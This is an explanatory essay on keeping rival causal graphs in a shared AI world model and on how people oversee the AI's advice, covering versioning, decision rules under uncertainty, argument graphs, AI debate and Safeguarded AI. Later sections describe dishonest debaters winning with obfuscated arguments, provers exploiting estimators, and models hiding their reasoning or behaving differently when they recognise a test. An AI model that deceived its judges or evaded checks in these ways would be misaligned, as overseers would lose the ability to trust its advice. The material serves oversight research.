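The members of a group can understand a causal graph perfectly and still disagree about one of its arrows. If neither data nor discussion settles the matter, they can store both structures and let the AI reason with each. This preserves a view that may turn out to be right and shows which pieces of advice depend on the dispute. But the group then needs a way to organize the rival structures and a rule for what the AI should do when they lead to different advice.

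### Four ways to store a disagreement

Wikidata records disagreement about individual statements. Historians' estimates of the deaths in China's famine of 1959 to 1961 range from about 15 million to 55 million, and editors can enter several of them, each with its own source. They can add *qualifiers*, such as a date, a method or the name of someone who disputes the figure, and give each statement a *rank* of preferred, normal or deprecated. A simple query returns the preferred statements if there are any and otherwise the normal ones.

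This works well for numbers but less well for causal links, because a rank doesn't show which claims belong together. If editors enter both "conflict causes poor yields" and "poor yields cause conflict" at normal rank, an AI that reads both gets a loop that neither side believes in.

Cyc, a project that Douglas Lenat started in 1984 to write down common sense in formal logic, groups claims into *microtheories*, each with its own assumptions. Claims within a microtheory should be consistent with one another, but they may contradict those in a different one. For example, vampires don't exist in the microtheory for the real world, but Dracula is a vampire in the one for Bram Stoker's novel. A microtheory can also inherit claims from a more general one. The aid agency could put everything its experts agree on, such as the effect of rain on crops, into a general microtheory, and then add two narrower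 ones, one with an arrow from conflict to yields and the other with an arrow from yields to conflict. Neither would contain a loop. The AI would still have to know which microtheory to use for a given question, and people disagree about that choice when the question is disputed.

A third method labels each conclusion with the assumptions it rests on. Earlier "truth maintenance" programs kept one consistent set of beliefs at a time and had to backtrack when they reached a contradiction. In 1986 Johan de Kleer published an assumption-based version that works with many sets at once. It records the smallest sets of assumptions from which each conclusion follows, and lists the sets that are inconsistent. De Kleer and Brian Williams used it to find faults in electronic circuits, where each assumption was that a particular component worked.

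Suppose the famine model contains four disputed assumptions:

1. Conflict lowers crop yields.
2. Poor yields cause famine.
3. Conflict causes famine directly, by closing roads.
4. Poor yields cause conflict.

Assumptions 1 and 4 together form a loop, so the program rejects any set that contains both. It labels the conclusions as follows:

| Conclusion | Enough to support it |
|---|---|
| Peace improves harvests | 1 |
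| Peace reduces famine | 1 and 2 together, or 3 alone |
| Irrigation reduces conflict | 4 |
| Irrigation reduces famine | 2 alone, or 3 and 4 together |

If a new survey refutes assumption 1, the agency can see at once that peace no longer improves harvests but may still reduce famine, if somebody still believes the roads matter. However, the labels show only whether there is an effect, not how large it is. They can also become very long, because twenty assumptions have more than a million possible combinations.

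Finally, the agency can keep separate versions of the whole model. *Tenfold*, a retrospective by the software research lab Ink & Switch, defines a *branch* as a variation of a document that people can edit independently. Writers eventually merge a branch into the main document or discard it, but a branch that holds a rival theory might stay open for years.

A branch, unlike a rank, can hold everything that changes along with an arrow. An editor who reverses the link between conflict and yields must also replace the probabilities of poor yields in war and peace with the probabilities of conflict after a poor or good harvest. A branch also stays linked to the common version, unlike a separate copy. When somebody corrects a rainfall figure in the common version, the software can make the same correction in the branch, so the two continue to differ only where people disagree.

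### Why models are harder to merge than text

Most programmers manage branches with Git, which compares files line by line. If two people edited different parts of a file, Git combines their changes automatically. If they edited the same lines, the person doing the merge has to resolve the conflict before the merge can finish.

Suppose the common version of the famine model contains only the link from poor yields to famine. In one branch, an editor adds "famine causes conflict". In another, a second editor adds "conflict causes poor yields". Each branch is sound, but merging them creates a loop from poor yields to famine to conflict and back to poor yields. If the two new links are in different parts of the file, Git will combine them without a warning.

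Comparing the two edits wouldn't reveal the problem either, because they conflict only through the link from poor yields to famine. The software has to check the whole merged graph. A longer loop may appear only when all the branches are merged, even though any two of them merge safely.

A merged model can be free of loops and still be incomplete, as with the two models of prison radicalisation. If one branch adds food prices as a cause of famine and another adds export bans, neither editor has said how likely famine is when prices are high and exports are banned.

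Text comparison also finds differences that don't matter. Lynch (2023), in *Structured Version Control for Scientific Models*, points out that parts of a scientific model can be rearranged without changing its meaning. If an editor sorts the famine model's variables alphabetically, Git may show dozens of changed lines even though the model makes the same predictions. Lynch proposes software that would go back to the last version two branches share, express each branch as a set of changes to the model's parts, and apply both sets. The merged model would keep every new variable from both branches, even identical ones, so if two editors both add "locusts", someone has to notice and remove the duplicate.

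Lynch also suggests that the software may have to store an unresolved merge conflict inside the model, as the version control system Pijul does with text. That would suit a shared world model better than making whoever starts the merge settle a dispute about the causes of war. For the loop above, the AI could keep three versions, each leaving out one of the three links. Ending conflict reduces famine only in the version that leaves out "famine causes conflict". The AI would still need a way to act on these rival graphs.

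### What CatColab and related tools offer

ARIA, a British research funding agency, judged in its *Programme Discussion Report* (2024) that current ways of describing digital twins (computer models of particular real systems) are inadequate for version-controlling probabilistic models. Its Safeguarded AI programme supports one attempt to do better, CatColab. The developer is the Topos Institute, a research organisation that applies category theory, a branch of mathematics about how structures relate and combine. According to its *CatColab* page, the institute wants people from citizens to scientists to contribute what they understand in a language they find comfortable, and wants to combine their models as automatically as "is consistent with finding truth".

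People currently edit a CatColab model together, as they would a Google document. The Topos Institute's *Declarative Models and Collaborative Modeling* (2024) concedes that this is slightly troublesome, because people may have different assumptions and not realise it. It proposes recording edits as meaningful changes to the model, such as adding a variable or raising a constant from 3.0 to 5.0, along with who made each change and why. People could then ask which assumptions produced a result, and how much the result would change under different ones. They could use De Kleer's labels to answer the first question, but would have to run the rival versions to answer the second.

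CatColab users can already build large models from smaller ones. In an example from the Topos Institute's *CatColab v0.4* (2026), a small diagram shows prey feeding predators and predators eating prey. A modeller uses it twice, once for rabbits and grass and once for foxes and rabbits, and the two copies share the rabbits. The Topos Institute's *CatColab v0.6* (2026) extends this to every kind of model the software supports. It also adds a history of timestamped edits, so users can undo changes and go back to earlier states. But it doesn't describe branches that people could develop separately and merge.

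Joining models in this way would not prevent the famine loop either. The predator and prey diagram is a loop, and CatColab is right to accept it, because diagrams of this kind are meant to show feedback. The five kinds of model in the Topos Institute's *Introducing CatColab* (2024) don't include Bayesian networks, which don't allow loops. An agronomist's link from conflict to yields and a political scientist's chain from yields through famine to conflict would therefore join into a valid diagram.

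The software does check that each arrow starts and ends at objects the user has declared. Ink & Switch's *changing the frame* demonstrates stricter checks on a dataset of American airline tickets. Each flight in it belongs to one direction of a journey, and each direction belongs to a ticket. A language model drafts the structure and proposes rules, for example that a flight and its direction must belong to the same ticket. A separate type checker tests each rule against the data. Many pass and some fail. This is a sensible division of labour because the language model can propose a wrong rule, but only the type checker determines whether the data satisfy it. For the famine model, such a checker could confirm that every harvest record refers to a real district, but it couldn't determine whether an arrow between conflict and yields points the right way.

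Storage is further along than merging. CatColab keeps its documents in Automerge, which combines edits from different computers so that all the copies end up identical, though they can still all contain the same loop. Ink & Switch's *Introducing GAIOS* announces a common platform, with version control based on Automerge, for the modelling tools of several Safeguarded AI teams. The lab has also worked on version control for a video game engine that stores its scenes as text. Git can track these scenes, but it doesn't preserve the relations between their parts, which can result in a project that won't open. Ink & Switch's *Version Control for Space and Structure* (2025) proposes version control that works with the scene's structure instead. A badly merged causal model may be harder to notice than a project that won't open, because it can still produce plausible forecasts.

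Dougherty (2024), in *version controlling worldmodels in safeguarded AI*, asked a mailing list whether Git might be enough for a first version, with a file recording which version of each component a model uses. He relayed one objection that applies to famine planning. If a model reads grain prices from a live feed, a saved version of the model doesn't show which prices the AI used. To reproduce a piece of advice, the agency would have to store the prices too.

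David Dalrymple, then the director of Safeguarded AI, replied with an idea close to de Kleer's. Each item in the model would carry a list of the versions that contain it. Rainfall's effect on yields would be stored once and marked as common to all versions, while each arrow between conflict and yields would be marked only with the versions that include it. Editors could then easily see how two versions differ, and a correction to a common item would apply to every version.

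### Acting on several graphs

Suppose the agency is left with two graphs. It gives a weight of 0.7 to the one in which conflict causes poor yields and 0.3 to the one in which poor yields cause conflict. By the earlier figures, ending conflict cuts the risk of poor yields from 0.4 to 0.2 in the first graph and leaves it at 0.4 in the second. The expected cut is

0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.14

Here the AI has kept each graph intact, used each one to make a separate prediction about the peace deal, and averaged the predictions. This avoids the spurious links that come from pooling everyone's probabilities first. The graphs can have different variables, as long as they all contain the action and the outcome.

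Suppose the agency could instead spend the same money distributing drought-resistant seed, which cuts the risk by 0.10 whichever way the arrow points. It could also split the money evenly between the two options and get half of each effect.

| Cut in the risk of poor yields | Conflict causes poor yields (weight 0.7) | Poor yields cause conflict (weight 0.3) | Weighted average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
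| Mediators | 0.20 | 0 | 0.14 | 0 |
| Seed | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Half on each | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.05 |

Averaging favours the mediators. It uses all the information in the weights and will do best over many decisions if the weights are about right. But the agency has a 30% chance of spending its whole budget on something that does nothing for the harvest.

A more cautious agency could act only where all the graphs agree that an action helps. That rules out spending everything on mediators and leaves the other two options. But the agency would then reject any action if the graphs disagree about whether it helps. If there were no seed to buy, it would turn down a 70% chance of halving the risk, even though neither graph predicts that peace would do harm.

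Guarding against the worst graph means choosing the option with the best worst case, which is the seed. This rule ignores the weights. Suppose an editor adds a third graph in which the seed spreads a blight and raises the risk by 0.30, and nobody gives that graph a weight above 1%. The rule no longer selects the seed, even though the seed's weighted average reduction in risk falls only from 0.10 to 0.096 at a weight of 1%. If anyone may add a branch, both this rule and the demand for agreement give every editor something close to a veto.

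A milder form of caution is to limit regret, the gap between what an option achieves and what the best option would have achieved under the correct graph. With the original two graphs, the largest possible regret is 0.10 for either the mediators or the seed alone and 0.05 for half of each, so an agency that wants to avoid a large mistake in either direction would split the money.

Averaging seems the best default for decisions that the agency makes often and can reverse. For irreversible decisions, it should also reject any action that causes severe harm in a graph with more than some small weight, such as 5%. This limits the harm if a serious minority theory is right, without letting a single eccentric editor block every decision.

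Keeping both graphs also lets the agency learn from what it does. The two graphs are equivalent, so more records of conflict and harvests can't change their weights, but the results of mediation can. After mediators end the fighting, harvests should be poor 20% of the time if conflict causes poor harvests and 40% if it doesn't. Suppose the agency picks ten districts by lottery, their harvests are independent, and its mediators bring peace to all ten. If two harvests are poor, Bayes' rule raises the weight on the first graph from 0.70 to about 0.85. If four are poor, the weight falls to about 0.45. Mediation is a better choice than seed only while that weight is above 0.5, so in the second case the agency should switch to seed. It could not have revised the weights this way if it had deleted the minority graph at the start.

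### Fairness when the causal graph is in dispute

The most developed work on acting under several causal graphs concerns discrimination. A prediction about a person is *counterfactually fair* if it would have been the same had the person's gender, race or other protected attribute been different, with background factors unchanged. Whether a prediction passes depends on the causal graph. For example, a score that uses people's subject of study may be unfair if gender affects which subject they study, but may be fine if it doesn't. Data often can't show which graph is right.

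In *When Worlds Collide* (2017), Chris Russell, Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed to make one prediction rule approximately fair in every candidate graph at once. For each graph, the rule's output for a person should differ by no more than a tolerance ε from its output for the same person with a different protected attribute:

|f(actual person) − f(counterfactual person)| ≤ ε

Training penalizes the prediction rule for breaking this limit in any of the graphs, but leaves it free to predict as accurately as it can within those limits. The graphs don't have to be merged. A larger tolerance, ε, allows more accurate predictions but makes them less fair. The method is a looser version of acting only where all graphs agree, because it allows this tolerance, and it applies only to fairness. It has been applied to data on law students and on reoffending.

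*Counterfactually Fair Prediction Using Multiple Causal Models* (Zennaro and Ivanovska, 2018) instead combines the graphs first. In its invented example, the head of a computer science department asks two professors, Alice and Bob, for models that score PhD applicants. Both models use age, gender, university department, final mark, work experience and cover letter. Both professors think gender affects work experience, but only Alice thinks it also affects which department applicants studied in.

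Two applicants are identical except for gender. Alice's model gives the woman 4.72 and the man 2.72, and Bob's gives them 3.34 and 2.84. To make the scores fair, the head of department:

1. votes on each link, starting with those nearest the score, and adds a link that wins a majority as long as it doesn't create a loop;
2. removes gender from the resulting graph, along with everything that gender affects in it;
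3. runs each professor's own model using only the variables that remain, averaging over the ones she removed;
4. averages the two results.

The department, mark and cover letter remain. Alice's model now gives both applicants 3.02 and Bob's gives both 2.31, so each applicant has a final score of about 2.67. The professors still disagree about how good the applicants are, but neither professor treats one applicant differently from the other any longer.

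The result is fair under the combined graph but not under Alice's. With two voters, a majority requires both, so the combined graph leaves out her link from gender to department. The score still uses the department, so if Alice is right, some applicants would have studied in a different department and received a different score had their gender been different. The vote overrules her on a question of discrimination, and the final scores don't show this.

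Zennaro and Ivanovska also describe the opposite order, in which the head of department first removes everything that gender affects in *either* professor's graph and then votes. This respects Alice's objection, but under the professors' equations, the cover letter is the only remaining factor that both accept as an influence on the score. A tolerance offers a middle option. Suppose the score added up department, mark and cover letter as Alice's equations measure them. Changing an applicant's gender would then change the total by at most 0.1, because the effects through department and mark partly cancel. The score would pass Russell and colleagues' test in both graphs with ε = 0.1, but fail it in Alice's with ε = 0.

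Zennaro and Ivanovska stress that the equations in this toy example have no deep meaning for admissions. But the same problem with the order of steps would arise in the famine model. If the agency votes on the graph first and looks for dangerous side effects afterwards, it will miss any that depend on a link that the vote removed. It should check each rival graph for severe harm before combining them.

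### Too many branches, and who chooses among them

Each disputed link can be present or absent, so ten of them allow 1,024 versions of the model, too many for anyone to maintain or compare. The agency can avoid most of this work by storing the ten disputes instead of the versions, as de Kleer and Dalrymple suggest. For a given decision, the AI then needs to consider only the disputes that affect the answer. If the case for a peace deal depends on two of the ten links, the AI has at most four combinations to examine. The agency can also close a branch when no action it might take would turn out differently there.

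Users may also pick whichever branch gives the answer they want. A ministry that doesn't want a peace deal could ask the AI to use the graph in which poor yields cause conflict, and present the answer as the shared model's advice. Forcing everyone to use one structure would do little to prevent this, because the ministry could make its own copy and change the arrow. The agency can at least make the choice visible by labelling every answer with the branch it came from and noting whether the other main branches lead to the same recommendation. Someone who reads "mediators would not improve the harvest" would then also learn that the graph with most of the weight predicts the opposite.

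The complaint that somebody still sets the weights and the default is harder to answer. Most people will use the default, just as most programs that read Wikidata never look past the best-ranked statements. Whoever approves changes to the default therefore has more influence than everyone who writes the other branches. Storing a minority's graph does little for that minority if the AI never consults it.

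Giving every branch equal weight is easy to exploit. Suppose conflict causes poor yields in one branch, and poor yields cause conflict in another. People who favour the second branch then split it into three that differ only in some detail about food prices. The first branch now has a weight of 0.25, the expected benefit of mediators drops to 0.05, and the agency buys seed, although no one has learned anything about conflict or harvests. The agency should attach weights to the disputed links instead, so that splitting a branch doesn't give its view more weight.

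For many decisions, the AI doesn't need an exact weight. It can report the probability at which its advice would change. Here, mediators are the better choice for anyone who thinks it more likely than not that conflict causes poor yields. Two experts who put that probability at 0.6 and 0.9 can stop arguing about the number, since both would send the mediators. If they put it at 0.4 and 0.6, their disagreement affects the choice, and the agency can spend its research budget on testing that one arrow.

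## Editing what an AI's conclusions depend on, in debate and oversight

Once the agency knows which parts of the model its AI's advice depends on, staff can correct those parts instead of the advice. Suppose the AI recommends sending mediators to a district because the model lists fighting there, but the fighting ended last year. If an official only overrules the recommendation, the wrong entry stays in the model, and the AI may later use it to advise on seed or road repairs. Correcting the entry changes every conclusion that depends on it. The entry is also easier to judge than the recommendation, because a local official may know whether there is fighting without knowing how to plan relief for a region.

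*Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (Akhtar and Freeman, 2026) describes the same problem in companies that make heating and cooling equipment. When a reviewer overrules an AI's label for a part, the correction may stay in an email that the AI never sees, so the AI repeats the mistake. When a reviewer approves a label with one click, the record shows that somebody agreed but not what they checked.

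Being able to edit premises also gives people more power than being able to reject answers. If an official wrongly deletes the entry about fighting, the advice on seed and roads changes too, even though the official never looked at that advice.

### Scoring a graph of arguments

An *argument graph* shows this power in its simplest form. It joins claims by links of support and attack, and software calculates how strong each claim is after taking the others into account. A common method is DF-QuAD, which Antonio Rago and colleagues published in 2016. Every claim starts with a base strength *b* between 0 and 1. The software combines the strengths of its supporters into one number, *s*:

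s = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…

It combines the attackers into a number *a* in the same way. The claim's final score is

b + (1 − b)(s − a) if s ≥ a, and b − b(a − s) if a > s

Suppose the claim "a peace deal would improve harvests" has a base strength of 0.5. The argument that farmers fled their fields during the fighting supports the claim with a strength of 0.8, and the argument that the worst harvests came before the fighting attacks it with a strength of 0.6. The claim then scores 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.6.

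| Edit | Supporters | Attackers | Score of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| Strike out the attacker | 0.8 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Strike out the supporter | 0 | 0.6 | 0.20 |
| Add a second supporter of 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.6 | 0.68 |
| Add an argument of 0.5 against the attacker | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.75 |

If the agency pays for peace deals that score at least 0.7, one edit decides the outcome. Deleting the objection is enough, but so is the edit in the last row, which leaves the objection in the graph for the next reader to judge. This is a good reason to let most editors answer arguments but not delete them.

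Akhtar and Freeman work through a similar case with invented data. An air handler has broken down, and the AI must record whether the cause was a faulty sensor or a loose part in the damper. At first, the sensor scores 0.907 and the damper 0.839. A reviewer then rejects an argument that relied on a service bulletin, because the bulletin doesn't cover that unit's serial number. The reviewer also adds a technician's note that replacing the sensor didn't help. The sensor's score falls to −1.016, below the damper's. Because Akhtar and Freeman chose the base strengths themselves, the example shows how edits affect the result but doesn't show whether the method finds the right cause.

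They also use a different scoring rule, under which an argument with a base strength of 0 still counts for 0.5 and one with a base strength of 1 counts for only 0.73. The number of arguments therefore matters more than how good each one is. In the peace deal example, removing the attacking argument raises the claim's score from 0.63 to 0.67 under their rule and from 0.60 to 0.90 under DF-QuAD. With the same threshold of 0.7, the agency would pay for the deal only under DF-QuAD, so whoever picks the rule and the threshold has as much influence as the person who edits the arguments.

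Both rules can count the same evidence twice. Two of the arguments for the faulty sensor come from a single warranty claim. In the peace deal example, a second supporting argument raises the score to 0.68 even if both arguments come from the same survey. To find the overlap, the software needs a record of where each argument came from.

The scores are also not probabilities. In the software that Akhtar and Freeman describe, the AI agent that writes an argument also sets the argument's base strength. A score of 0.6 for an arrow from conflict to yields therefore doesn't mean that the arrow has a 60% chance of being right, and the agency shouldn't use the score as a weight when it averages rival graphs. An argument graph is better suited to recording why the causal model includes an arrow, leaving the causal model to predict what a peace deal would do.

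### Redoing only what an edit affects

After an edit, the AI has to work out which of its conclusions still stand. It could start again from the beginning, but a language model that repeats a task may change conclusions that had nothing to do with the edit. Manivannan (2026), in *BoardroomAI*, presents a prototype that tries to redo only the affected parts. AI specialists in fields such as finance and law discuss a decision and store their evidence, assumptions, objections and conclusions in a graph. A person can step in at any point, in eight ways:

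| Intervention | Effect |
|---|---|
| Add | Creates an item and links it to others |
| Retract | Makes an item inactive but keeps its history |
| Replace | Adds a new version of an item and keeps the old one |
| Challenge | Makes a claim contested, but not false |
| Confirm | Records that the person accepts an item, which doesn't count as evidence for it |
| Prioritise | Changes how much a criterion matters and reopens the rankings that use it |
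| Override | Replaces the recommendation with the person's own decision and keeps the objections |
| Resolve | Answers an objection or closes it for a stated reason |

Like de Kleer's program, the software stores the alternative sets of premises that would support each conclusion. If somebody retracts the premise that conflict lowers yields, the conclusion that peace reduces famine is weaker but still has support, because conflict also closes roads. If they retract the claim about roads too, no complete set of premises is left, and the specialists must revisit the conclusion. Starting from the edit, the software rechecks whatever depends directly on each changed item, and stops at any item whose status and supporting reasons are unchanged. It then calls on only the specialists responsible for the affected items.

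In Manivannan's main example, a company plans a product launch with a budget of 100 million and then cuts it to 40 million. The plan to pay for advertising fails, but the legal conclusions and the case for working with regional partners still hold.

Manivannan tested the search for affected items on 600 computer-generated graphs with 64 to 512 items. The search found exactly the affected items every time while inspecting 15% of each graph on average. Following every link downstream from the edit required inspecting 60%, and only about a tenth of those items had changed.

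These results assume that the graph contains every dependency. When Manivannan deleted 10% of the links at random, the search missed about 9% of the affected items on average and found the complete set in only 60% of cases. With 30% of the links missing, it found the complete set in 24% of cases. The full design restarts the whole discussion if the links look unreliable, but Manivannan switched that safeguard off for this test. A graph that many people edit will lack some links. People may also add false links, and Manivannan didn't test the effect of those.

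A second test used AI agents on 12 invented business decisions. Redoing only the affected parts preserved everything that should have stayed the same, but the system reached a valid decision in just six cases and declined to decide in the other six. Redoing everything produced a valid decision every time. The agent that wrote the recommendation had received the parts that changed, but often lacked the unchanged constraints and criteria it needed to choose between options. Manivannan proposes sending those too, but hasn't yet tested this. Redoing only the affected parts also reduced calls to specialists by only 11%. A program made the interventions, so the test didn't examine whether people would understand the graph well enough to make good ones.

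Other recent proposals also have one program write the arguments and a different one calculate what follows. In *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2026), a language model drafts a graph in which each argument points to its source text, and a separate solver works out which conclusions stand. If the result is to recommend a drug and a doctor adds that the patient has a condition that makes it dangerous, the solver recalculates and may reverse the recommendation, without the doctor having to persuade the language model.

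Jain and Khurana want the AI to be harder to overrule. In their programme, collaborative causal sensemaking, a person and an AI edit a graph together, and unlike the graph in BoardroomAI, it lasts from one decision to the next. They sketch a training objective that rewards good results and separately penalises differences between the person's and the AI's beliefs about causes and differences between their goals. An AI could avoid both penalties by agreeing with whatever the person believes. They therefore also want it to present contrary evidence when an expert seems to be wrong, and suggest testing this by having the expert state a mistaken opinion. It is hard to see how to set the penalties so that the AI disagrees at the right times.

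### Debate, and flaws that nobody can find

Systems such as BoardroomAI rely on a person to notice which premise is wrong. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having a second AI look for it. In *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question that is too hard for a human judge. One breaks its answer into smaller claims, and the other picks a claim to dispute. They repeat this with the disputed claim until they reach something the judge can check. In a debate over a large piece of software, for example, the judge might only have to check which version of a library is installed. The judge sees only one path through the dependencies, and the hope is that a dishonest debater loses because its opponent will always choose the path that leads to the flaw.

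In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano report experiments with human debaters that undermined this hope. A dishonest debater could often construct an argument that was certainly wrong somewhere, though neither side could find the error. They call these *obfuscated arguments*. Their simplest example, which they don't expect to cause trouble in practice, concerns a very large product of two primes. A quick test proves that the number has factors, but nobody knows how to find them in a reasonable time. The dishonest debater claims that it has none, because there are none below some value X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but can't say which without factoring the number.

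The trick also worked on the physics questions in the experiments. The dishonest debater chooses a supporting claim that would probably be true if the answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. It then defends that claim in the same way. After many rounds, it has either reached a true claim or collected enough false ones to prove almost anything.

Checking steps at random doesn't help much. Suppose an argument has 100 steps, all of them necessary, and the judge has time to check ten. If one step is wrong, the judge will miss it 90% of the time. If the judge initially thinks the argument is equally likely to be honest or to have a single flaw, finding ten correct steps should raise the probability that it is honest from 50% to only about 53%.

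A large causal model has the same weakness even if nobody is trying to deceive. If a conclusion needs 100 links and each is independently 99% likely to be right, there is only a 37% chance that all of them are right. A reviewer could find every link convincing and still have no good reason to trust the conclusion.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) responds by changing the second debater's job. The first debater, the *prover*, still breaks its answer into smaller claims. The second, the *estimator*, only has to state how likely the claims are to be true, separately and together, rather than find the flaw. The prover then picks one claim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low, gaining points if it is right and losing them if it is wrong. The debaters then break that claim down, and human judgment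 settles the last round.

Suppose the prover makes ten claims, exactly one of them is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each claim a 90% chance of being true and predicts that one of the ten is false, so the argument as a whole fails. If the prover replies that 90% is too low for a particular claim, it gains 0.1 points when the claim is true and loses 0.9 when it is false. On average, it gains 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, so it has no reason to create a flaw it can't locate.

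The estimator might also use low probabilities to defeat correct arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues need two main assumptions to rule this out. First, an honest prover must be able to answer every smaller claim it makes. Second, the argument must be *stable*. If each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability ρ × ε of changing, where ρ is a fairly small number. They give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies support. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong before the majority changed, so ρ is 4. But if a conclusion needs 20 claims to all be true, ρ is 20, because their chances of being wrong could add up.

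If no stable argument exists for a true answer, the protocol rejects the answer. This is a safe way to fail, but it may rule out answers to much of what people want to ask. Barnes and Christiano had already concluded that a judge could trust a long argument if it could survive a few errors, but they believed that many important decisions have no such argument. The protocol provides a proper guarantee for robust arguments but does not remove this limit. For a causal model, the lesson is to prefer conclusions that several independent routes support. For example, the conclusion that peace reduces famine is safer if harvests and roads each support it than if it depends on every link in one long chain.

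The guarantee also has practical limits. Each extra claim in a step multiplies the estimator's computation by about eight, so a step can contain only a few claims. An honest prover's guaranteed average reward shrinks by a factor of ρ at each level. With ρ at 4 and three levels, it is 1/256 of the most the prover could win in the final round, which is a weak training signal. The first version of the main theorem was also wrong because of how it defined stability, and three researchers who then joined as authors found and fixed the error.

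Guan and Hou (2026) made the first attempt to train AI systems this way. In *When Debate Fails*, two copies of a small language model debated questions about long passages of text, and larger models replaced the human judge. The training consistently failed to produce truthful reasoning. Either the provers learned to exploit weaknesses in the estimator, or both sides settled into debates that revealed nothing. Guan and Hou argue that size alone doesn't explain this. But their models had about one billion parameters and sometimes failed to state a valid probability, so the experiment is weak evidence of how the best models of late 2026 would do.

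### If several judges can change the dependencies

The theory of debate assumes one consistent source of human judgment and a fixed rule for how smaller claims combine into a conclusion. In a shared world model, both assumptions may fail. Suppose the prover argues that a peace deal reduces famine because conflict lowers yields and poor yields cause famine. If a judge adds a direct link from conflict to famine halfway through the debate, the estimator's probabilities apply only to the old argument, and the debaters have to start again.

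Debaters would also be rewarded for getting judges to make edits that help their side. If a judge can delete a dependency, a debater may find it easier to persuade the judge to do so than to defend the claim it leads to.

When judges disagree, the estimator ends up predicting the judges' opinions instead of the truth. If half the judges believe that conflict lowers yields and half don't, and the debaters can't tell who will judge the last round, the estimator does best by answering 0.5 whether or not conflict lowers yields.

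A vote among the judges can produce a result that most of them reject. Suppose one judge accepts both that conflict lowers yields and that poor yields cause famine. A second accepts only that conflict lowers yields, and a third accepts only that poor yields cause famine. Each claim has a two-to-one majority, so a panel that votes on the claims concludes that conflict causes famine by lowering yields. If the panel votes directly on that conclusion, it is rejected two to one. The agency has to choose the voting method before the debate, or a debater will argue for whichever method favors their side.

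Several judges can correct one another's independent mistakes, but not the ones they share. Irving, who helped design both forms of debate, warns that systematic human bias can make the approach unsafe before the debate begins. His example is AI safety research, where people like to be optimistic about new schemes. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* also lists good human input as an assumption and treats it separately from the problem of obfuscated arguments.

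Each debate should probably use one fixed version of the model. Judges who think a dependency is wrong could file an edit, and the agency could hold a separate debate about that dependency. If the edit succeeds, the debaters would repeat the original debate on the new version. This is slower, but it prevents anyone from winning an argument by changing the model partway through.

### Verifying an AI's actions against a model

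Safeguarded AI, the British programme that supports CatColab, gives a shared model a larger role. In the original plan, which Dalrymple (2024) set out in *Safeguarded AI*, an AI could act only if a proof showed that its actions were safe according to a mathematical model of the world. The process had four parts:

1. AI assistants and human experts write a model of the setting, such as an electricity grid.
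2. They write a safety requirement, for example a limit on the probability that somebody is injured who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing.
3. An AI searches for a proof that the system meets the requirement, and a small, trusted program checks the proof.
4. A "gatekeeper" lets the system operate within those limits, with a simpler backup system to take over if the checks fail.

Such a proof establishes safety only if the model is right. Suppose an AI distributes grain, and a proof shows that the chance of severe hunger in any district is below 1%. If the model has no link from conflict to road closures, the proof can be valid and people can still starve when fighting closes the roads to their district. How far the proof can be trusted therefore depends on who writes and approves the model.

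In Dalrymple's plan, AI assistants would draft the model under the supervision of experts in the field, and teams of people would audit it. Diverse groups of stakeholders would deliberate about which risks were acceptable and decide whether to deploy a system. This division is sensible, since experts know more about how a grid fails and the public has a better claim to say how many blackouts it will tolerate. But both groups should help choose the model's variables, because if the experts leave out how long a blackout lasts in poor areas, the stakeholders can't set a limit on it.

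The programme has since changed course. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that general AI models had improved faster than Dalrymple expected, so there was less need to train special ones. ARIA cancelled that part of the programme and moved its £18 million to the software tools. In May 2026 a new director, Ammann, published a second version of the plan, *Safeguarded AI*, and wrote that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient by using AI to model and verify important systems, starting with cybersecurity.

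People still have to check the models. Ammann points out that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust comes to depend on the safety requirements and the assumptions around them, so people must audit both carefully. The aim is for a small human team to steer and audit a much larger number of AI agents. HASH, a software company, leads the work on how to do this, according to its chief executive, Vilkinsons (2026), in *Safeguarded AI*. The plan still includes the goal of making safety requirements close to what the affected public would endorse after reflection, but it treats how to do so as an open research question.

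Under the new plan, the famine model would count as scientific modelling, along with models of epidemics and the climate. For these subjects, where the causal structure is uncertain, Ammann says the goal of verification may have to shift "from correctness to consistency". A checker could then confirm that the agency's conclusions follow from its graph, but not that the graph's causal arrows are correct.

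### Whether the answer follows from the visible model

Correcting a premise only helps if the AI uses it. This is easy to check when a separate program calculates the result, as in Vasileiou and colleagues' design, because anyone can repeat the calculation from the stored graph and compare the answers. Akhtar and Freeman propose that auditors do this.

When a language model reads the graph and then writes its advice, it is much harder to establish whether the advice depends on the graph. The model may have reached its answer from its training and mentioned the graph afterwards. British government evaluators reported in 2026 that leading AI models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and that they have become better at controlling what their written reasoning shows when asked to do so. An explanation that cites the right arrows is therefore weak evidence that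 the AI relied on them.

The agency can test this by editing a copy of the model. If it deletes the link from conflict to yields and asks the same question, the AI should stop recommending mediators to improve the harvest. If the advice stays the same, the AI was not using that link. The agency should also check that the advice stays the same after an edit that shouldn't affect it, such as renaming a variable. These tests cover only the links that somebody thinks to try, and an AI that recognises a test may behave differently in ordinary use.

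For important decisions, it would be safer to let an ordinary program calculate the effects of each option from the graph. The language model could turn a question into a calculation and explain the result. If the model's own answer differs from the result, it should have to propose an edit to the graph and give reasons. The difference may be useful, since the model may be drawing on text that the editors haven't read.

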